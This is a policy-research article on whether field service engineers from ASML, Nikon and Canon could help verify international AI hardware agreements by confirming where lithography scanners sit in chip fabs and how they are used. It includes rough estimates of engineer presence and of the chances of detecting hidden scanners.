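# Vendor service engineers as a source of information on lithography scanners in chip fabs

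## Lithography scanners and why an AI agreement would track them

A lithography scanner is a machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, one small field at a time. Chip factories (fabs) cannot make modern processors without scanners. Three companies make almost all of the world's scanners: ASML of the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon of Japan. These vendors' field service engineers install, repair and upgrade the machines inside customers' fabs.

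Several researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit AI by limiting the hardware it runs on. A government that joined one would want to know where other countries keep their scanners and what those scanners print. Vendor engineers already visit the scanners to service them commercially, so they may know some of this. How much they could contribute depends on the kind of scanner and on what governments need to know about it under the agreement.

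### How scanners work and how they differ

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Many of those machines add material to the wafer or remove it, and the scanner determines where. It uses lenses or mirrors to project a shrunken image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. It exposes one rectangular field, shifts the wafer and exposes the next. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath, and the wafer returns to the scanner for another layer, dozens of times in all.

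How fine a pattern a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, uses to judge export controls on lithography:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners can print smaller features because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), against 193 nm or more for deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older and more common kind. Immersion scanners, the most capable DUV machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35.

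Chip engineers usually speak of pitch, the distance from one line to the next, which is at best twice the critical dimension. With k1 at its minimum of 0.25, an immersion scanner can reach a pitch of about 71 nm in a single exposure, and a standard EUV scanner can reach about 20 nm. The pitches achieved in real processes are somewhat larger.

| Kind of scanner | Wavelength | Finest pitch in one exposure, in theory | Vendors |
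|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | about 20 nm (standard lens) | ASML |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm, through water | about 71 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| Other DUV | 193 nm and longer, through air | about 104 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |

SemiAnalysis gives the tightest metal pitch at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, as 64 nm for its "16 nm" process, 40 nm for "7 nm" and 28 nm for "5 nm". (The process names are labels for generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) All three pitches are too fine for one immersion exposure, so a fab without EUV uses multi-patterning. It builds one dense layer in several coarser steps, either by exposing the wafer repeatedly with shifted patterns or by growing extra lines alongside the printed ones. Halving the pitch is enough for 64 and 40 nm, but 28 nm requires dividing it by four, which SemiAnalysis describes as generally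 the furthest DUV can go before it stops making economic sense.

ASML sells every kind of scanner in the table, and its *2025 Annual Report* divides DUV sales into immersion machines and three older lines. Nikon competes with ASML in immersion, while Canon sells no immersion or EUV scanners. Even the most advanced fabs keep older machines, because the upper wiring layers of a chip are coarse and don't need an expensive scanner. An observer therefore learns much more about what a fab makes from seeing an EUV machine than from seeing a Canon machine.

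A fab can make advanced chips without EUV scanners, so finding none there is only weak evidence that it doesn't. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without a single EUV scanner. SMIC also has a 5 nm process that relies on immersion scanners. This approach costs much more per wafer and produces more defective chips. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) says that no alternative to ASML's EUV machines exists at 5 nm and below. That has to be a judgement about competitiveness, because the arithmetic above shows that immersion scanners can physically make such chips. A state that wanted AI chips badly enough might pay the difference. An agreement that tracked only EUV machines would miss the immersion scanners that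 China's own AI chips depend on.

### Why an agreement on AI hardware would reach back to scanners

Most proposals for limiting AI hardware start with counting the chips, putting them in monitored data centres and checking what they do there. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that such a scheme also has to stop newly made chips from escaping it. If it does, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins; otherwise they have to keep searching. Controlling new chips means controlling fabs, which consist largely of machines. IAPS puts equipment at 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, and McGuire (2025) gave the same share in testimony to Congress.

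Among those machines, the scanner is attractive to track partly because only a few firms make scanners, and in small numbers. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all kinds in 2025, down from 380 the year before, which is few enough that a register could list every machine by serial number. There are also few customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips at 14 nm or below.

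Scanners are also hard to smuggle and to run without outside help. Liu (2026) notes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that an EUV system weighs about 180 tonnes, travels by cargo plane and needs extensive installation, calibration and service. Immersion machines are smaller but also need upkeep from their maker. A hidden fab would therefore have to obtain scanners and keep them working. Shavit suggests that countries could detect one another's new fabs by monitoring the supply chain for lithography equipment.

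Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because a plant of the necessary size and complexity is too hard to build in secret. They expect hidden data centres to defeat an agreement well before hidden fabs do. This is a reasonable objection to tracking scanners, though it applies less to a known fab that secretly holds more scanners than its owner has admitted. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the amount of computing needed for a dangerous system to fall. Smaller and simpler fabs would then start to matter, and they argue that tracking the equipment as well as the chips would then strengthen control over fabs.

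A more serious weakness is that the approach depends on there being only three vendors. Chinese toolmakers are trying to build their own scanners, which would not appear in any foreign vendor's records. It is uncertain how soon this will matter. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that new lithography tools take years to become commercially viable, and that Chinese chipmakers still bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five leading suppliers in the United States and allied countries, 66 percent more than in 2022.

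### What existing verification proposals say about fabs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes on-site inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind. Inspectors would look for EUV machines to learn what kind of chip the site can make, and could work out its maximum output from the number of lithography machines. Suppose a fab has ten EUV scanners, each exposing 150 wafers an hour, and its chips need 15 EUV exposures per wafer. Running around the clock, the fab can finish at most 10 × 150 × 24 / 15 = 2,400 wafers a day. If the owner had hidden two more scanners, the true maximum would be 2,880.

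Other papers also propose inspecting fabs, though with different aims. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests random visits to check that production lines are not making unregistered AI chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses sabotage, specifically whether the chip that leaves the fab matches its design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The gaps between visits are one reason to consider getting information from people who are in the fab for other purposes, such as vendor service engineers.

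The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts lithography machines among "AI chip manufacturing equipment" and limits the movement of that equipment more tightly than the movement of chips. Chips could pass between member states with a presumption of approval, but moving equipment would require the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, and sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The tighter limits are meant to address the risk that a country might join, build up its fabs and then withdraw, since an AI chip is useful for a few years but a chip-making machine keeps producing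 for many. The paper's commentary suggests EUV machines as one of the first inputs to monitor. The agreement's article on chip production regulates the sale and transfer of machines but has no clause on servicing them.

None of these proposals specifically suggests asking the vendor's staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest. It would have intelligence agencies and an international body track EUV machines, and its fab inspections include interviews with employees. It also proposes keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. An ASML engineer might well be on such a list, but the purpose would be to notice if a covert project recruited them, rather than to learn what they know about the scanners. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and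 Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) would supplement every other method with "human sources", through a broad right to interview people and a channel for tips, but it doesn't specify which people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of its six layers of verification, but it focuses on the AI workforce. It rates whistleblowing and interviews as simple and backed by ample precedent, but uncertain in effect, since much depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

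Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which only three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. Their comparison divides information from people into whistleblower protections, human intelligence and interviews, and the monitoring of researchers' employment. Vendor engineers would fit under the first two headings, but neither the comparison nor any of the fab provisions described above mentions them. This looks more like an oversight than a rejection. The MIRI draft suggests that states looking for undeclared chips could interview technicians who know how data centres are built, but nobody seems to have proposed the same for technicians who know how fabs are equipped.

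### Two claims to check, and two ways a declaration can fail

An engineer's knowledge could help check two kinds of claim. The first is that a scanner with a given serial number is in a given fab. The second is that the fab uses that scanner in a given way, for example to print phone chips and no AI chips, or doesn't use it at all. Evidence for one may not help with the other, because a scanner can be where its owner said it would be and still print chips the owner never mentioned.

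Under an agreement, both claims would normally begin as a declaration, a report by the owner or its government to the body that checks compliance. Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct and complete, and the same terms apply here. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should include.

Suppose a country declares one fab with four immersion scanners, all printing phone chips. A visitor finds four scanners with the right serial numbers and sees phone chips coming off the line, so the declaration appears correct. It would still be incomplete if there were a fifth scanner behind a locked door or in a building two hundred kilometres away, and the visitor might not know about it.

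Baker and colleagues divide their verification problem the same way, into checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. Baker (2023) describes how a fab owner might cheat. An owner might declare every machine but understate output, which would make the declaration incorrect. Instruments on the machines, or a comparison with the fab's purchases of materials, could expose this. An owner might also hide extra machines inside a declared fab, which would make the declaration incomplete. Inspectors would then have to search for the machines, compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms, and watch the gates for incoming machine parts. Inspectors can't watch the gates of a fab they don't know about, so for undeclared fabs Baker relies on satellites and other intelligence, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and the sales of companies that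 supply fabs.

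## What service engineers do inside a fab and how often they are there

Vendor engineers learn about a fab by working on its scanners, so their knowledge depends on what they do there and how often they come. Servicing a scanner can go on for decades. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a line that dates from the early 1990s, are still running, and ASML intends to keep them going until at least 2035.

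### From delivery to removal

ASML assembles and tests most new scanners at its headquarters in Veldhoven, then partly dismantles them for transport. DHL's article *Focus on the details* reports that in 2018 ASML's largest model needed 20 trucks and filled the holds of three cargo aircraft. ASML's engineers reassemble the machine in the fab. *Customer Support Engineer-Scanner*, an ASML job advertisement for Shanghai, lists the steps as unloading the components, inspecting them for damage, and assembling, aligning and testing the machine. It gives no durations, but installing a machine that arrives in 20 truckloads will occupy a team for much longer than a service call.

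The engineers then show that the scanner meets its specification at the customer's site, a step called acceptance. This can take months for a new model. ASML shipped its first EXE:5200B, an EUV machine with a larger lens opening, in early April 2025, and listed demonstrating its full specification at a customer's site among that year's milestones. Acceptance should be faster for later machines of the same model.

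The people who install a scanner often don't maintain it. Zero G Talent's *UIR engineer-Wuxi*, a repost of an ASML advertisement, describes a separate job for upgrades, installations and relocations. Installers know which fab a machine went into and when, and the engineers who maintain it know whether it is still there.

Once the scanner is in production, engineers return for scheduled maintenance. Nikon includes monthly preventive maintenance in every service programme it offers in the United States, according to Nikon Precision's *Programs*. ASML gives no fixed interval but says it plans maintenance around its customers' production schedules. In ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, a 2026 advertisement for a job in Wuxi, the engineer works within a time window agreed with the customer and must have the parts, tools and instructions ready when it opens. The advertisement also lists the paperwork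 that follows: work orders, field service reports and "pass-downs", the notes one shift leaves for the next.

Breakdowns are more urgent. A stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's careers page *Customer Support*. At €2,000 a minute, a full day would cost almost €2.9 million. Chipmakers therefore want engineers and spare parts close by. ASML says on its support page that it meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours, from stores near its customers' machines. Some of those stores have clean rooms where staff prepare components before delivery.

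If the engineers on site can't fix a fault, they pass it up a chain of specialists. ASML's *Regional Technical Support Engineer* describes one such job in Shanghai, which involves travelling half the time. The next level up is a global support centre for DUV machines, whose engineers diagnose difficult faults for the field teams and travel about a quarter of the time, according to ASML's *Senior Technical Support Engineer*. A difficult repair can therefore bring the fab to the attention of people in other cities or countries who otherwise have no connection to it.

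Engineers also upgrade machines in place. During 2025 ASML upgraded NXE:3800E scanners already in fabs to the standard of those it was then shipping, which expose 220 wafers an hour. Such upgrades can raise a fab's maximum output without a new machine arriving, which affects any estimate based on the number of scanners. The vendor knows which machines it has upgraded, but an inspector counting scanners from the aisle probably wouldn't.

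Scanners are sometimes relocated, and ASML supplies planning, installation engineers and rented tools for the move. It will also refurbish or upgrade the machine as part of the same project. Nikon Precision's *Support and Training* describes similar help with moving machines in and out. An engineer who works on both ends of a move learns where the scanner was and where it went. But customers don't have to buy these services. A chipmaker with skilled technicians might move an older machine without telling the vendor, at the risk of damaging it or failing to realign it.

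First owners rarely scrap their scanners, and many chipmakers sell machines they no longer need. ASML refurbishes older systems and offers service to the new owners. Nikon's service companies also sell used equipment. When the vendor handles the resale, its staff see the machine leave one fab and may install it in the next. If one chipmaker sells directly to another, the vendor might not know where the machine is until the buyer asks for parts or help.

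### What the customer's own technicians do

Customers' technicians do some of this work themselves, so the vendor has fewer reasons to visit. ASML encourages this up to a point. Its field engineers teach customers to use the machines and do routine maintenance, and it runs formal courses for them in the Netherlands and Taiwan. ASML also has a DUV lithography training centre in Shanghai, where its own and its customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. Customers can also download manuals, courses and some ASML software tools from the CustomerNet portal.

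The vendor is therefore not the only source of instructions or basic skills. Customers depend on it more for spare parts, upgrades, the special tools for installing and moving machines, and specialists who have seen the same fault in other fabs. Keith Braunmueller, a group leader at ASML, says engineers normally follow written procedures, but a lot of what they know from experience can't go into a procedure (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020, *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*, an article on ASML's website). It is less clear how many of a scanner's software functions need a password that only the vendor's staff have. Some of the technology also falls under US export controls, and candidates for the job in Wuxi must be authorised to use it.

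The service contract sets how many hours a week a customer can call on the vendor. Nikon Precision describes three levels of cover. The standard warranty comes with the machine and covers eight hours a day, five days a week. Customers can pay for two higher levels, Standard Response and Premium Response, which cover up to 24 hours a day, seven days a week. All three include repair labour, monthly maintenance, software updates, spare parts other than consumables, and help from specialists with serious faults. Nikon promises to respond within 24 hours under both the warranty and Standard Response.

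This kind of service cover entitles the customer to call an engineer, but doesn't require one to be on site the rest of the time. A Nikon engineer who came only for monthly maintenance would see each machine about twelve times a year. The engineer would notice within a few weeks if a scanner had been removed, but nobody from the vendor would see what the fab was doing in the weeks between visits. The monthly visits may also stop if the customer lets the contract lapse.

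At the largest fabs, the vendor's engineers are more like resident staff than visitors. ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance* describes frontline engineers who each serve one fab, some of them on night shifts, and others who travel to breakdowns, installations and relocations. ASML's *Technical Support Generalist* advertises a job on a team that trains on both EUV and DUV machines and serves Intel's site in Chandler, Arizona. An engineer on such a team might see the same scanners every working day for years.

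The travel a job requires gives some idea of which kind of engineer it is for. ASML's *Technical Support Engineer*, a post for EUV specialists in Phoenix, involves 10 percent travel, the scanner job in Shanghai 25 percent and the Wuxi job 50 percent. Some of that travel may be for training, but the engineer in Phoenix probably knows one or two sites well, while the one in Wuxi may know several less thoroughly. The Wuxi engineer's broader knowledge could be more useful to a government that wants to track scanners across a country.

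### Fab rules and remote support

Each chipmaker decides who needs an escort, where outsiders may go and what they may carry. An engineer who works in the same fab every day plausibly has more freedom to move around than a specialist who flies in for one repair, though both may have to stay in the scanner area. These differences would matter to anyone relying on what engineers see, because engineers with the same job title may have seen anything from a single row of machines to the whole production floor.

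Chipmakers are especially wary of cameras. Jared Fredrick, who managed ASML's DUV support centre for North America, told Wolff Zatezalo that bringing any camera into a customer's fab was "still very taboo", and that bringing one that streams video was even more so. An engineer is therefore unlikely to leave with photographs and would have to rely on memory and the service report, which belongs to the vendor.

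The pandemic forced some chipmakers to become less strict about cameras. In March 2020 travel restrictions prevented ASML from flying its experts to customers, and within days more than 100 of its staff built a remote service based on augmented reality. An engineer in the fab wears a Microsoft HoloLens headset or holds up a smartphone so that an expert elsewhere can see the same view and talk the engineer through the repair. The team completed its first full service job this way on March 20.

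Remote support through augmented reality mostly replaces journeys by experts. Braunmueller said that an unexpected fault had previously taken at least 24 hours to get a response, and that augmented reality saved time in such cases, but saw less value in it for planned and complex jobs. Somebody still has to be at the machine to change the part, so a fab that relies on remote experts may have nearly as many vendor engineers inside as before, but fewer visitors from abroad. This is a loss for verification if the engineers on site are all local employees whom their government can pressure, since the travelling expert would have been a more independent witness. The loss is partly offset because an expert in another country now gets a live view of the clean room, though only of what the camera points at and only if the customer allows the connection. Wolff Zatezalo was writing in May 2020, only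 weeks after the first use, so the article is weak evidence of how common the practice has since become.

Other remote work needs no camera. ASML uses diagnostic software to predict faults before a machine stops, and performance-monitoring software to find where a fab is losing productivity. According to ASML's *Hillsboro at a glance*, staff at its largest US customer support site, in Hillsboro, Oregon, monitor and correct machine errors and also do maintenance and installations. ASML claims it can detect any EUV machine going offline, presumably through data connections of this sort. Better prediction also turns some emergency visits into planned ones, so the customer has more notice of when an outsider will be at the machine.

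### How much of the time an engineer is at a machine

ASML's careers page gives more than 10,000 customer support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines, or about two each. If each engineer works 40 hours of a 168-hour week, the average number on duty per machine at any moment is:

2 × 40 / 168 = 0.48

This is a generous upper limit. The "around 10,000 customer support employees" in the 2025 annual report include applications specialists, who help customers get better results from their machines, as well as service engineers. The report gives the number of installed systems only as "thousands", so the careers page is the better source for that figure. The careers page also mentions more than 1,000 customer support employees at headquarters, who assist colleagues in the field. According to the Shanghai advertisement, the engineer should expect to spend more than half the time in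 the clean room. The table applies these corrections in turn, with an assumed 15 percent for leave and training.

| Assumption added at each step | Engineers per machine at any moment |
|---|---|
| 10,000 staff, 5,000 machines, 40-hour week | 0.48 |
| 1,000 of the staff work at headquarters | 0.43 |
| The rest spend half their hours in the clean room | 0.21 |
| 15 percent of working time goes to leave and training | 0.18 |

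A figure of 0.18 means about 31 engineer-hours per machine per week. If engineers usually work in pairs, somebody from ASML is at the average machine for around 15 hours a week. The true figure could be higher, because the advertisement gives half as the minimum share of time spent in the clean room. It could also be lower, because some of the 10,000 engineers look after measuring and inspection equipment instead of scanners. Even so, engineers are there more often than formal inspectors, who might come a few times a year.

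The ratio of engineers to machines seems to have risen. An older ASML page gives more than 6,000 engineers for more than 4,000 machines, or 1.5 per machine, which would put the upper limit at 0.36. DHL's 2018 article mentions only 2,000 field engineers, but that category may be narrower than today's "customer support", so the increase since then is probably smaller than it looks. Revenue also suggests an increase. ASML reported that sales of services and field upgrades grew by 26.2 percent in 2025, twice as fast as sales of machines, and attributed this partly to the growing number of machines in use and partly to upgrades of EUV scanners.

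The average is a poor guide to any particular scanner, since ASML doesn't spread its engineers evenly. If 1,000 of the 5,000 machines were new, complex ones with six engineers each, and the other 4,000 had one each, the average would still be two, but four machines in five would have half that. ASML publishes no such breakdown. Its separate EUV and DUV teams, and the resident engineers at large chipmakers, suggest that EUV scanners get the most time. Immersion scanners in a big fab probably come next. Older machines get less, and the people who understand them are becoming scarce. ASML lists the loss of knowledge as experienced engineers retire as one of the difficulties of keeping the PAS 5500 running.

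The size of the fab may matter even more than the kind of machine. At 0.18 engineers per machine, a fab with 20 ASML scanners would have between three and four ASML engineers in its clean room at any time of day or night. Even if they were working on only two of the scanners, they would probably hear if another had been removed. A site with a single scanner, even with average attention, would be without an ASML engineer more than four-fifths of the time. Vendor engineers are thus present most often in large, well-known fabs and least often in the small sites that would be hardest to find under an agreement.

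### ASML, Nikon and Canon compared

Most proposals would need this information from China, where ASML has relatively few people. ASML's tax report for 2025 lists 2,043 full-time employees in China, 5 percent of its workforce, compared with 4,576 in Taiwan, 2,678 in South Korea and 8,317 in the United States. These figures cover all jobs. About 3 percent of ASML's 16,448 research staff, or roughly 490 people, are in China, which leaves about 1,550 in service, sales, manufacturing and administration combined. The same subtraction leaves about 4,080 in Taiwan, even though China was ASML's largest market in 2025 and Taiwan its second largest. One likely reason ASML has more staff in Taiwan is that fabs there have EUV machines and China's don't.

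Export rules keep some engineers out of some Chinese fabs, but ASML's workforce in China has grown through several years of tightening controls. ASML had fewer than 500 local staff in 2017 and more than 1,500 by August 2022, the South China Morning Post reported. neo_english (2023), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, put the figure at more than 1,600 and also listed 16 offices, 12 warehouses and a repair centre. In April 2026 ASML was planning to recruit about 300 more people in China, including installation and customer service engineers, according to *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (Liu, 2026).

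Most of these engineers are probably local hires. According to the Wuxi advertisement, local branches do the service work in their own regions. Yicai Global's *ASML Is Hiring in China as Dutch Chip-Making Gear Maker Expands* reports that ASML hires polytechnic graduates in China for frontline maintenance and installation. Foreign specialists may still come for difficult jobs, but ASML will need them less often because it has regional experts in Shanghai.

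Nikon publishes much less about its staff. Nikon Precision's *About Us* says its US and European service companies together have nearly 700 employees in sales, service and customer support, but Nikon gives no comparable figure for China or the world. Nikon says it supports more than 8,000 machines. That is more than ASML, but it includes steppers, an older type that exposes a whole field at once instead of scanning across it. These figures can't be used to work out the number of machines per employee, because the machine count is worldwide and the staff count covers only the US and Europe. For mainland China, Nikon's *Worldwide Network* lists one company, in Shanghai, which maintains machines and sells used ones.

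| | ASML | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | more than 5,000 | more than 8,000, including steppers |
| Support staff | around 10,000 worldwide | nearly 700 in the US and Europe, including sales |
| Presence in mainland China | 2,043 employees of all kinds in 2025 | one service company, in Shanghai; staff numbers not given |

Nikon's engineers travel to customers, as ASML's do, so having one office address doesn't confine them to Shanghai. But without staff numbers, we can't estimate how often they are in Chinese fabs. The monthly maintenance in Nikon's US programmes is the best available guide to how often they might visit a machine under contract, though Nikon's Chinese company may offer different terms.

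The size of Canon's service force in China is also unclear, but it matters less for AI hardware because of the kinds of scanner Canon sells. Its engineers could still be useful witnesses in some advanced fabs, where an engineer repairing an older machine may work within sight of another vendor's immersion scanners.

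## What engineers can confirm about where a scanner is

The hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* would require states to report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of AI chips and of the machines that make them. A scanner vendor already has most of this information for the machines it services, because it has to send engineers and parts to the right building. Servicing also tests the information. An engineer can't realign a scanner that has left the fab, and would discover an empty cabinet when opening it to work inside, even if it might fool a visitor in the aisle.

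If an owner declares a scanner that the vendor services, the vendor can usually confirm that the declaration is correct. It knows much less about whether the declaration is complete, because its engineers go only where customers call them.

### How a visit ties a machine to a place

A visit normally begins with a work order that gives the customer, the site, the machine and the job. At the fab, the engineer finds the scanner in its bay (the slot it occupies in a row of machines), does the work and files a report. Parts also travel to and from the fab. An ASML advertisement for a field engineer in Leuven, Belgium, lists receiving modules, crating replaced ones for shipment, and documenting parts that arrive defective. These steps give the vendor records that the fab's owner can't easily alter.

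| Record | What it proves | How it could be wrong or stale |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Which machine the engineer worked on | Someone could swap the nameplate; a rebuilt machine may have a new number |
| Configuration record | The model, options and software at the last update | Somebody other than the vendor may have upgraded the machine since |
| Installation report | The vendor assembled and aligned this machine at this site on this date | The owner may have moved or sold the machine later |
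| Bay position | Where in the building the engineer found the machine | The owner can rearrange or renumber the bays |
| Parts delivered | Someone ordered a part for this machine | The part may still be in a warehouse, or in a different machine |
| Completed work order | An engineer did a job at this site on this date | The engineer may have picked the wrong machine from a list of near-identical ones |

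No single record establishes where a particular scanner is. A serial number has no address attached, and the office may have typed the address on a work order before anyone left for the fab. The best evidence is a report by an engineer who knows which building they are in and enters the serial number after reading it from the machine itself. If the number was already filled in and the engineer only signed the form, the report adds little.

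Deliveries of spare parts are weaker evidence of where a scanner is than they seem. ASML keeps spares near its customers' machines, so a delivery may show only that someone in the region wanted the part. An owner could also order a part for a declared scanner and fit it to a hidden one. Returned parts may be more informative. ASML gives a reuse rate of 90 percent for parts returned from the field and the factory, so it evidently receives many used parts. If ASML had logged serial numbers at installation, it would have reason to ask questions when a worn part from one fab's scanner came back from a different fab.

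HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Spec Sheet* shows how much detail a configuration record can hold. The sheet, dated July 2006, describes a DUV scanner with serial number 4416, which its owner called ASM15, and compares it feature by feature with the owner's preferred "golden configuration". The scanner appears to run an older software version and to lack four options, including one that fine-tunes the exposure dose. An engineer with access to the machine could check every line, and a substitute scanner would be unlikely to match them all.

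The sheet is poor evidence of location, though. It places the scanner in "Fab 1" without naming a company or city, and the machine has probably moved since, because the document ended up with an auction lot. The sheet also seems to contain typing errors. Some part numbers have a digit too many or too few, and the two entries for the same barcode reader differ by one digit. A serial number copied by hand could easily have the same kind of mistake.

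An owner who wanted to hide a removal might put another scanner of the same model in the bay and swap the nameplates. The engineer would have a fair chance of noticing, because the major components have their own serial numbers and each lens has its own small optical errors. Some immersion scanners can measure those errors with a built-in sensor. *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1950Hi*, a listing by the equipment broker Moov, includes such a sensor in the specifications of a used machine from 2010. The vendor would have to keep earlier measurements and compare them with new ones, which an ordinary repair doesn't require.

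The light in a modern DUV scanner comes from a laser, a large machine with its own service engineers, who provide another check on the scanner's location. ASML's *Field Service Engineer Cymer* advertises a job at Cymer, ASML's laser-making subsidiary, for an engineer who looks after an assigned set of installed equipment and completes service reports. Scanner 4416 had a laser from Gigaphoton, a Japanese competitor of Cymer. If Gigaphoton serviced it, a company independent of ASML also knew where the scanner was.

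Each of these records describes a particular day, but scanners are so hard to move that a few records can show where one was over a much longer period. An engineer who finds the same scanner running in the same bay in March and April can be fairly sure that it wasn't printing chips somewhere else in the weeks between. If the last visit was three years ago, the scanner may have been moved since.

A scanner's configuration records can become outdated even if the scanner never moves. Current export rules let ASML do basic maintenance on scanners in China but restrict upgrades that would materially improve them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. If a fab got such an upgrade from someone else, ASML's records would be out of date until an ASML engineer inspected the machine. A mismatch between the records and the machine therefore doesn't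 prove that the owner swapped in a different scanner.

The customer's name can also mislead. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, describes substitute companies that could still receive American chipmaking equipment when restricted Chinese firms could not. An engineer could confirm that a scanner is at the buyer's address without knowing which company controls it.

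### How much repeated visits add

Suppose, as an illustration, that a scanner has disappeared from a declared fab, and that each later visit has a 90 percent chance of revealing and recording that it is gone. Each visit then has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* visits succeeds is:

1 − (0.1)ⁿ

One visit gives 90 percent, and two give 1 − (0.1)² = 99 percent. No visits give 1 − 1 = 0.

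Independence is a strong assumption. If the same engineer comes twice and both times accepts the story that the scanner is away for refurbishment, the second visit adds almost nothing. Or suppose there is a 5 percent chance that something suppresses every report, such as a manager in the vendor's local office who is afraid of losing the customer. For one visit still to have a 90 percent chance overall, it must succeed about 94.7 percent of the time when nobody is interfering, and fail 5.3 percent of the time. Two visits then give:

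0.95 × (1 − 0.053²) ≈ 94.7 percent

More visits can't raise this above 95 percent. Sending an engineer who reports to a different office would help more than sending the same one again.

The owner also influences how often engineers visit. A customer who has secretly moved a scanner won't ask the vendor to maintain it, and will probably cancel the next appointment. An engineer visiting neighbouring machines might still notice the gap, and is quite likely to in a large fab with vendor staff on the floor every day. A site with only one scanner may get no further visits.

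The vendor might still notice that a customer has stopped calling. But customers also drop service contracts to save money or because a machine is idle, so a lapsed contract is only a reason to look more closely.

### Owners can choose which scanner to move

As a second example, suppose a country has declared 100 scanners and the vendor services 70 of them. If the owner moves one at random, there is a 70 percent chance that the vendor services it. With a 90 percent success rate per visit, the chance of detection is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent after one visit to each serviced machine, and 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 69 percent after two.

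An owner who intends to cheat has no reason to pick a scanner at random, because the owner signs the service contracts and knows which 30 scanners the vendor's engineers never visit. If the owner moves one of those, service visits cannot reveal it, however often engineers visit the other 70.

Formal inspectors who checked 70 of the 100 scanners could do better than service engineers who visited the same number, if the inspectors chose scanners at random and the owner couldn't predict the choice. Every scanner would then have a 70 percent chance of being checked. Service visits follow commercial need, which the owner can predict and partly control.

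Vendor records could still make inspections more efficient. Suppose inspectors can check ten of 100 scanners, one of which is missing. If they choose from all 100, they have a 10 percent chance of picking the missing one. If they rely on the vendor for the 70 it services and choose from the other 30, the chance rises to 33 percent, provided the missing scanner is among those 30. An agreement could also require a service contract for every declared scanner, which would remove the owner's easiest choice, a scanner the vendor doesn't service. This wouldn't help with undeclared scanners, because an owner would be unlikely to take out a contract on a machine it was hiding.

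### Resold, stored and hidden machines

Vendors also lose track of machines through ordinary resale, without anyone trying to deceive them. *Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021) follows one machine through three owners. Micron, the American memory-chip maker, bought it in the 1990s, and an investment bank later arranged its sale to a second company. ASML then refurbished it, upgraded it to a different model and sold it to a third company, which uses it to make chips for virtual reality.

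Ted Shafer, the ASML sales manager who recounts this history, was working for the investment bank when it handled the second sale and later returned to ASML. ASML might have heard about the sale anyway if the new owner had asked for service, but this was not guaranteed. Hofman describes the machine's history as typical of its kind.

That machine was far too old to make AI chips, but immersion scanners are resold in the same way. Moov lists its 2010 scanner as used and still "Installed / Running", with no serial number or location on the page. The broker also offers logistics, transaction insurance and refurbishment, so a buyer could take over the scanner without involving ASML, though installing it would be difficult.

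Service engineers don't visit a scanner that is still in its crate, because it needs no maintenance. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which favours tighter export controls, that China had received about 343 immersion scanners since 2012. About 179 of them were ASML's NXT:1980i model, bought in 2024 and 2025. It is unclear how many of the more capable machines are running. SemiWiki, a chip industry website, argues that China has bought more equipment than its fabs will need in the near future, and imagines the surplus sitting in a warehouse.

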